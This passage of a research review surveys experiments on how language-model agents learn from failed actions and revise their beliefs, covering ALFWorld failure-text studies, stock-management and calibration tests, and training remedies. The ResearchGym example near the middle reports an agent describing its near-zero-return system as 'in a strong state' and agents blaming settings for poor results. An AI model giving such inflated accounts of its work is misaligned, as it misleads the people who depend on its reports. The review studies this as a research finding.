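Runs with many failed actions succeed less often, as we would expect if failures make an agent worse. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model completed 40.1% of tasks when its record contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the record.

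The pattern is similar in larger models. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of ALFWorld runs without errors and 33.3% of runs with at least one. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 78.1% and 27.8%. But hard tasks cause both errors and failure, so these gaps are weak evidence of what effect the errors themselves have.

To isolate the effect of invalid actions, Wang and colleagues paused Qwen3-8B's runs a quarter or half of the way through and edited the record. They added one to three invalid actions with their error messages, but left the simulated house and the number of remaining moves unchanged. In a matched version, they instead added the same number of neutral turns of the same length. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with an unedited record.

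| Turns added | Failures, added at 25% | Neutral turns, at 25% | Failures, added at 50% | Neutral turns, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Failures lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. Three complete repetitions of the experiment at the earlier point gave almost the same results, so the effect is real in this setting. It is much smaller than the 33-point gap between clean and error-filled runs. With three added turns, about two thirds of the loss came from the extra text alone.

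The extra drop from failure text also did not grow steadily with the number of failures. At the earlier point, it was 3.8 points for one failure, 1.9 for two and 2.6 for three. Real runs with many errors contain far more failure text than the researchers added, so these results don't establish how much of the 33-point gap comes from failure text.

When the researchers deleted real failures from the agent's record, success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points with one failure deleted and by 13.6 to 20.0 points with two. These gains are less informative than the insertion results because deletion also shortened the records, and the researchers did not compare them with records that had the same amount of neutral text removed. The two-failure result also comes from a different group of runs, because only runs with at least two failures could be included.

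When Gumaan removed each failed step and let Qwen2.5-0.5B try again, the share of failed calls that were exact repeats rose from 31% to 80%. The model always wrote its most probable continuation, so it made the same mistake again when returned to the same context. Wang and colleagues instead deleted failures from partway through longer records, where later turns could remain and change what the agent did next.

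The experiment measured Qwen3-8B's success, not its beliefs. The failure text may have led the model to copy bad actions, distracted it from the task or made it abandon a sound plan. Only the last would be an overreaction to failure, in which a belief moved too far.

### Failing to revise and failing to act

An agent that persists with a failing method may still believe the method will work. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning research, one agent predicted that its method's returns would improve substantially, but they stayed near zero. It later described its system as in a strong state when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. Agents in these tests tended to blame poor results on settings or short training times and seldom questioned the approach itself.

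Stated optimism is only indirect evidence of belief, but token probabilities show signs of the same failure. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracked the probability that Qwen3 models gave to the right answer during games of Twenty Questions. The models updated this probability poorly even when the researchers controlled for question quality.

Other agents form a correct belief and then act badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six conditions that the models could not observe directly, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, occasionally caused trouble. Each week the model placed an order and explained its reasoning, and another model checked whether the explanation named the real problem.

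The skill score in the table is 0 for a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 for a Bayesian program that receives the same weekly information as the models but also has the exact probabilities behind the simulation.

| Model | Periods of trouble it named | Average delay | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 |
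| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 |

The two models that identified problems fastest did worse than the rule that ignored problems. In one run, DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure, then spent far more on stock and precautions than the two-week closure warranted. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the runs with a jump in freight prices, it never locked in its shipping rate, even though it identified such conditions in its explanations.

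However, a model can identify a problem and still misjudge its effects. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested but stopped ordering because 104 units were already on their way, though many of those units were held up by the same congestion. Its diagnosis was right but its expectation of when the stock would arrive was wrong, so this was partly a failure to revise its beliefs. Deb and Krishnan also report that models ran out of stock more often in troubled weeks when they had diagnosed the problem than in those when they had missed it. This is probably because the worst problems are the easiest to notice, so the stockout rate after a correct diagnosis doesn't reliably measure how often models fail to act.

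A simpler task leaves less room for such hidden errors of belief. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, walk through a small grid to a goal. They describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These examples don't establish how often this happens, and the model had no record of its earlier moves. But they show that a model can answer a question about the world correctly and still act in a way that doesn't fit its answer.

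Gumaan measured only the probability of the next call, so his models may have been ready to repeat failed calls either because they hadn't learned from the error message or because they had learned from it but didn't act on what they learned. Researchers could separate the two by asking the model, just before it acts, how likely the call is to work. If it answers 90%, it has learned nothing from the error message. If it answers 5% and makes the call anyway, the message changed its belief, but something else, such as copying, determined its action.

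## Ways to make agents learn better from their own results

After a wrong prediction, an agent has to notice the error, change its belief by the right amount and act on the new belief. In the experiments described so far, models failed at every step. Those controlling household robots missed setbacks, Gemma overreacted to contradiction, and some models in the stock-keeping task identified the problem but then ordered badly. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the others.

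In *self-correction*, a model reviews and revises its own answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. By 2026, researchers were asking when self-correction helps. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) treats the benefit as dependent on the task, and *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy in small models. Some developers now train models to correct themselves, as in SCoRe, a 2025 method.

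The task matters partly because the same tendency to revise can raise accuracy that starts low and reduce accuracy that starts high, as with the repeated challenges described earlier. To find out whether a model revises too readily, researchers need to measure both how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it changes right answers to wrong ones.

### Removing or editing past answers

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed past answers from real conversations and had four models, including GPT-5.2, write the next reply. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one written from the full history. Replacing the past answers with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better, and used about an eighth of the context. Keeping only the latest exchange also often worked as well as keeping the full history. Keeping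 only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it substantially.

Much of the history was unnecessary because 36.4% of the later user messages made sense by themselves. Old answers could also cause errors. In one conversation, the user asked for code using one method and later for code using another, and the model, with the old code in its context, carried over a setting that did not belong in the new code. But when a user writes that "the second one is not working", the model needs the history to identify the second one.

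Most of the past answers in this experiment came from the original conversations, not from the model under test. When the researchers used each model's own answers instead, keeping only the user's messages often worked about as well as keeping the full history.

Ordinary conversations rarely include outcomes, so these results do not show whether removing a model's answers helps it learn from outcomes. Hiding an answer removes the model's choice-supportive bias, which may not always help because that bias can offset another one, as it did when Gemma 3 27B received opposing advice.

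Another option is to correct the old answer. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, replaced the wrong passage in a model's answer, deleted any later text that depended on it and let the model continue from there. GPT-5-mini, which had access to the correct answer, found the errors and made the edits. To see which part of the method helped, the researchers also tried sending the edited answer as a new message, which left the old mistakes in the context. The table gives cumulative accuracy after the last round of feedback.

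| Test and model | First answer | Ordinary feedback | Edited answer sent as a message | Edited in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Hard mathematics, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Science (GPQA), Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Science (GPQA), Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

On the science questions, most of the gain from in-place editing came from locating and correcting the error. For Qwen on mathematics, all of it came from removing the old text. In-place editing also helped when the feedback identified an error without giving the correction, but someone still had to find the error.

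The edited context contains no sign that the model was ever wrong. This helps the model finish the current answer but would be bad for its calibration, because after nine corrected answers it would have a record of nine successes. A developer could avoid this by keeping the original mistakes in a separate log.

Summaries can also lose important information. In *ABBEL*, an agent updates a written summary of its beliefs after each observation and chooses its action based only on the summary. This shortened the context considerably, but in some of the six test environments the agents performed worse because they discarded useful information or updated the summary wrongly.

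### Giving a model its record of hits and misses

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, added to the context instead of cutting it. They had Llama-3.1-8B, o3-mini, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20B play a game of 50 four-option questions about common misconceptions. The model answered each question and stated a confidence *c* between 25% and 99%. Its score was

- 30 log₂(4*c*) for a right answer
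- 30 log₂(4(1 − *c*)/3) for a wrong answer

A model that states 90% confidence gains 55 points if its answer is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99% confidence, it gains 60 or loses 187. This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a model gets the highest expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

In three other tests, the researchers then put the record of the game before each new question. The record listed every answer, confidence and score, along with running averages and a label such as "overconfident". They also told the model to think step by step. The main measure was *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

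| Added to the prompt | Calibration error | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.311 | 63.5% | 0.641 |
| Record | 0.279 | 62.6% | 0.658 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 0.166 | 77.8% | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.130 | 77.4% | 0.677 |

Most of the improvement came from the instruction to reason. The record reduced calibration error by 0.032 when used alone and by 0.036 when added to that instruction. Reasoning helped partly because the models got more answers right where they were already confident. On school mathematics problems, for example, it raised Llama's accuracy from 13% to 85%.

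More evidence sometimes made these models perform worse, which should not happen to a Bayesian. Llama's calibration error on a test of academic knowledge rose from 0.329 to 0.382 when the game had 100 rounds instead of 50. On school mathematics, the error was lower with a 10-round game than with a 50-round game.

The researchers also tried a rule under which a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses. This rule is not proper, although they call it that, because a model with a 60% chance of being right would maximise its expected score by stating 99% confidence. Records from this game still worked nearly as well, with an average difference in calibration error of 0.011. The models were probably responding to the list of hits and misses or to the "overconfident" label, not to the incentives in the scoring rule.

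The record also helped on different subjects, and it did little harm where a model was already well calibrated. With both additions, gpt-oss-20B's error on school mathematics rose from 0.011 to 0.013. But Fang and colleagues measured only overall calibration, and a model can have the right average confidence while still weighting its successes and failures wrongly.

Subtracting a fixed amount from an agent's estimates corrects them for only one length of record and leaves the asymmetry in place. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and starts with an estimate of 50%, but adds 6 points after each success and subtracts only 2 after each failure. After four successes and four failures, its estimate is 66%, and subtracting 16 points brings it back to 50%. The same subtraction would give 38% after one success and one failure, and 66% after eight of each.

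Researchers could test for asymmetric updating by adding five hits to one copy of the record and five misses to another, then comparing the changes in confidence with the Bayesian benchmark. They would also need to measure the model's belief at several points. *BayesBench* (2026), which tracks models' beliefs as evidence arrives over several turns, reports updating errors that may not show up in final-turn accuracy.

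### Telling a model to be rational

Instructions are easier to add than a record, but they have had only small effects on biased forecasts. Bini and colleagues found that the "rational investor" instruction helped modestly. It told models to maximise *expected utility*, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Versions that added further useful information did not reduce the biases.

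Gao and colleagues got better results with Qwen3-32B by defining extrapolation bias in the prompt and telling the model to avoid it. The slope that measures overreaction hardly changed at a persistence of 0 (−0.456 to −0.438), but it went from −0.260 to −0.150 at a persistence of 1. In the stock forecasts, the weight on the latest month's return fell from 0.39 to 0.23, whereas the "rational investor" instruction had raised it to 0.43.

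A warning like this only pushes models to react less, so it might make forecasts worse on series where they already react too little, such as the unstable demand series. Gao and colleagues did not test it on such a series.

### Training on better forecasts

Gao and colleagues got much larger changes by *fine-tuning* Qwen3-32B, which means training it further on chosen examples. They trained it on about 30,000 forecasting problems with the best possible forecasts as answers, then tested it on new series. After this training, the slope was no longer significantly different from zero at any persistence. At a persistence of 0, it moved from −0.456 to −0.073. The table shows the trained model's results for series with a long-run average of 0.

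| Persistence | Slope | Standard deviation of the best one-step forecasts | Standard deviation of Qwen's one-step forecasts | Average of Qwen's two-step forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.073 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.059 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.068 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | −0.045 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.003 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 3.1 |

The one-step forecasts clearly improved after training. At a persistence of 0, their standard deviation fell from 18.9 to 4.0, which would reduce the typical error from about 27 to just over the minimum possible of 20.

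The slope is weaker evidence because two equally variable but independent forecasts give a slope of −0.50 at a persistence of 0, however small their errors. Qwen's slope came closer to zero partly because its two-step forecasts, with a standard deviation of 12.1, remained much noisier than its one-step forecasts.

Training also added an upward bias to the two-step forecasts. At a persistence of 0, their average rose from 3.0 to 6.0, when it should have been 0. Like the Martingale Score, the slope does not detect this kind of constant error.

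A similar problem appeared in the stock forecasts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. After training, the model followed trends less. The weight on the latest return fell from 0.39 to −0.12, past the −0.05 found in actual returns. But the model also became far too optimistic. Its average forecast rose from a gain of 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%.

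Both tests used new data but the same kind of task as in training. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the copy trained on number series forecast stocks better, or whether either copy reacted differently to positive and negative errors. The prompts also didn't include Qwen's past forecasts, so the training taught it to interpret a series better but not to learn from its mistakes.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

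Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs during training, can use the agent's own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5-7B do household tasks in ALFWorld. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Once the attempt had ended, every step earned a reward of

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

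where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Like the logarithmic rule in the calibration game, this is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the true chance of success is 20%.

| Stated confidence | Reward after success | Reward after failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Hathidara tried four variants of this reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while a control that rewarded only the correct answer format made no difference. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

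As Hathidara acknowledges, much of this improvement came from learning how rare success was. The agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts, but failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have a calibration error near zero and an average squared error of 0.054. The trained agents did only slightly better, with squared errors between 0.044 and 0.054.

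Confidence in the first three steps did become more informative. Its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%.

This could mean that the agent had learned which tasks were hard, or how to tell when an attempt was going badly. To separate the two, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but there was no clear sign that it updated better during an attempt.

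Hathidara repeated the training in TextWorld, a set of text-based games. The AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback. The gain was only 0.07 over the first three steps and disappeared over the whole attempt, so this isn't evidence of better learning from results either. The agent was trained separately in each environment, so the method works in more than one environment, but the experiment doesn't show that the learned skill transfers between them.

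One variant gave successes and failures equal total weight within each task. If one attempt in six succeeds, that success counts five times as much as each failure. The best constant confidence for that task is then 50% rather than the 17% success rate, so the reward is no longer proper. The variant still did about as well as the others, perhaps because the many tasks with no successful attempts pushed confidence down. Hathidara did not measure whether the variant changed how the agent responded to good and bad results.

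### Rewarding fewer failures

Wang and colleagues showed that failure text in the context can harm later performance, and they trained agents to produce less of it. Their method scores each attempt on whether it completed the task and on the share of its tool calls that ran. If two attempts both fail, the training favours one in which nine out of ten calls ran over one in which five out of ten did. The researchers standardise the two scores separately before combining them. When they instead added the share of calls that ran directly to the reward, failure text increased in three of six settings.

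The six settings covered charts, household tasks and mathematics with Python, each with two sizes of model. Compared with training on task success alone, the method raised accuracy by 3.3 to 10.0 percentage points and cut the share of failure text by 27% to 68%. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 31.2% to 41.2%, and failure text fell from 8.7% to 2.8% of the record.

The method prevents failures, which is different from teaching an agent to learn from them. It gives the same penalty to a careless call and to a sensible experiment that happens to fail. Among ALFWorld attempts that contained at least one error, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 21.0% to 52.4%. This might mean that the model had learned to recover, or that the remaining errors were less serious. On charts, however, the smaller model's corresponding rate fell from 19.4% to 10.7%. Wang and colleagues did not measure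 beliefs, and they trained the agents separately for each kind of task.

### Learning when to keep a belief and when to change it

Training can also reward an agent's beliefs directly. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for long tasks, where an agent's beliefs can drift and a reward at the end gives little indication of which step went wrong.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, tested a reward of this kind on BeliefTrack, a set of puzzles with exact answers. In one puzzle, a hidden rule labels sets of three numbers "yes" or "no", and the model lists every candidate rule that still fits the evidence. In the other, it lists the faults that could explain readings from an electrical circuit. BeliefTrack measures three kinds of failure:

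- **Failed Stay:** new evidence changes nothing, but the model gives the wrong list.
- **Failed Update:** a correction to earlier evidence changes the right list, but the model does not give the new one.
- **Failed Isolation:** the model gives the right list until someone adds irrelevant text, such as flattery or an appeal to authority.

The researchers trained two copies of each model, one on each puzzle. The reward was the number of items in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If the correct list is A and B and the model answers A, B and C, it earns 2/3. The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, in the order Stay, Update, Isolation.

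| Version | Number rules | Circuit faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47%, 60%, 84% | 43%, 63%, 95% |
| With instructions on tracking evidence | 49%, 69%, 81% | 47%, 64%, 81% |
| Trained on number rules | 6%, 8%, 19% | 20%, 21%, 35% |
| Trained on circuit faults | 31%, 34%, 42% | 12%, 16%, 16% |

The original rates look especially high because the researchers ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. If runs failed independently at the same rate, a reported 47% would correspond to about 19% per run. But large models also had this problem, with GPT-5.2 and two others showing error rates between 20% and 47% in a pilot test with irrelevant text.

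Instructions helped the older Qwen2.5-7B somewhat but mostly worsened Qwen3.5-9B's Stay and Update results. Training reduced failures by 71% on average across both models. The improvement also carried over to the other puzzle, though less strongly, and to irrelevant text, which the training had not included. Both puzzles involve ruling out candidates from a list, so the transfer between them is fairly narrow.

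These results come closer to testing for asymmetry than those for the other remedies. If training had only made the model change its beliefs less often, it would have become better at keeping them and worse at changing them, but it improved at both. However, the first two rates reflect more than overreaction and underreaction. A model whose list was already wrong can fail the Stay test without changing anything, and the Update test also requires it to bring back candidates it had ruled out.

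The researchers also found signs that the untrained model did not always act on its beliefs. When they asked it to rank all the candidates, it sometimes ranked first a correct candidate that it had left off its list. Training made this less common.

BeliefTrack tests how models respond to outside evidence, but it could be adapted to test how they respond to the success or failure of their own predictions. The model would predict each "yes" or "no" label before seeing it, and researchers would then compare its errors after right and wrong predictions. Because the puzzle determines the correct list at every turn, they could match cases in which a right and a wrong prediction should rule out the same number of rules.
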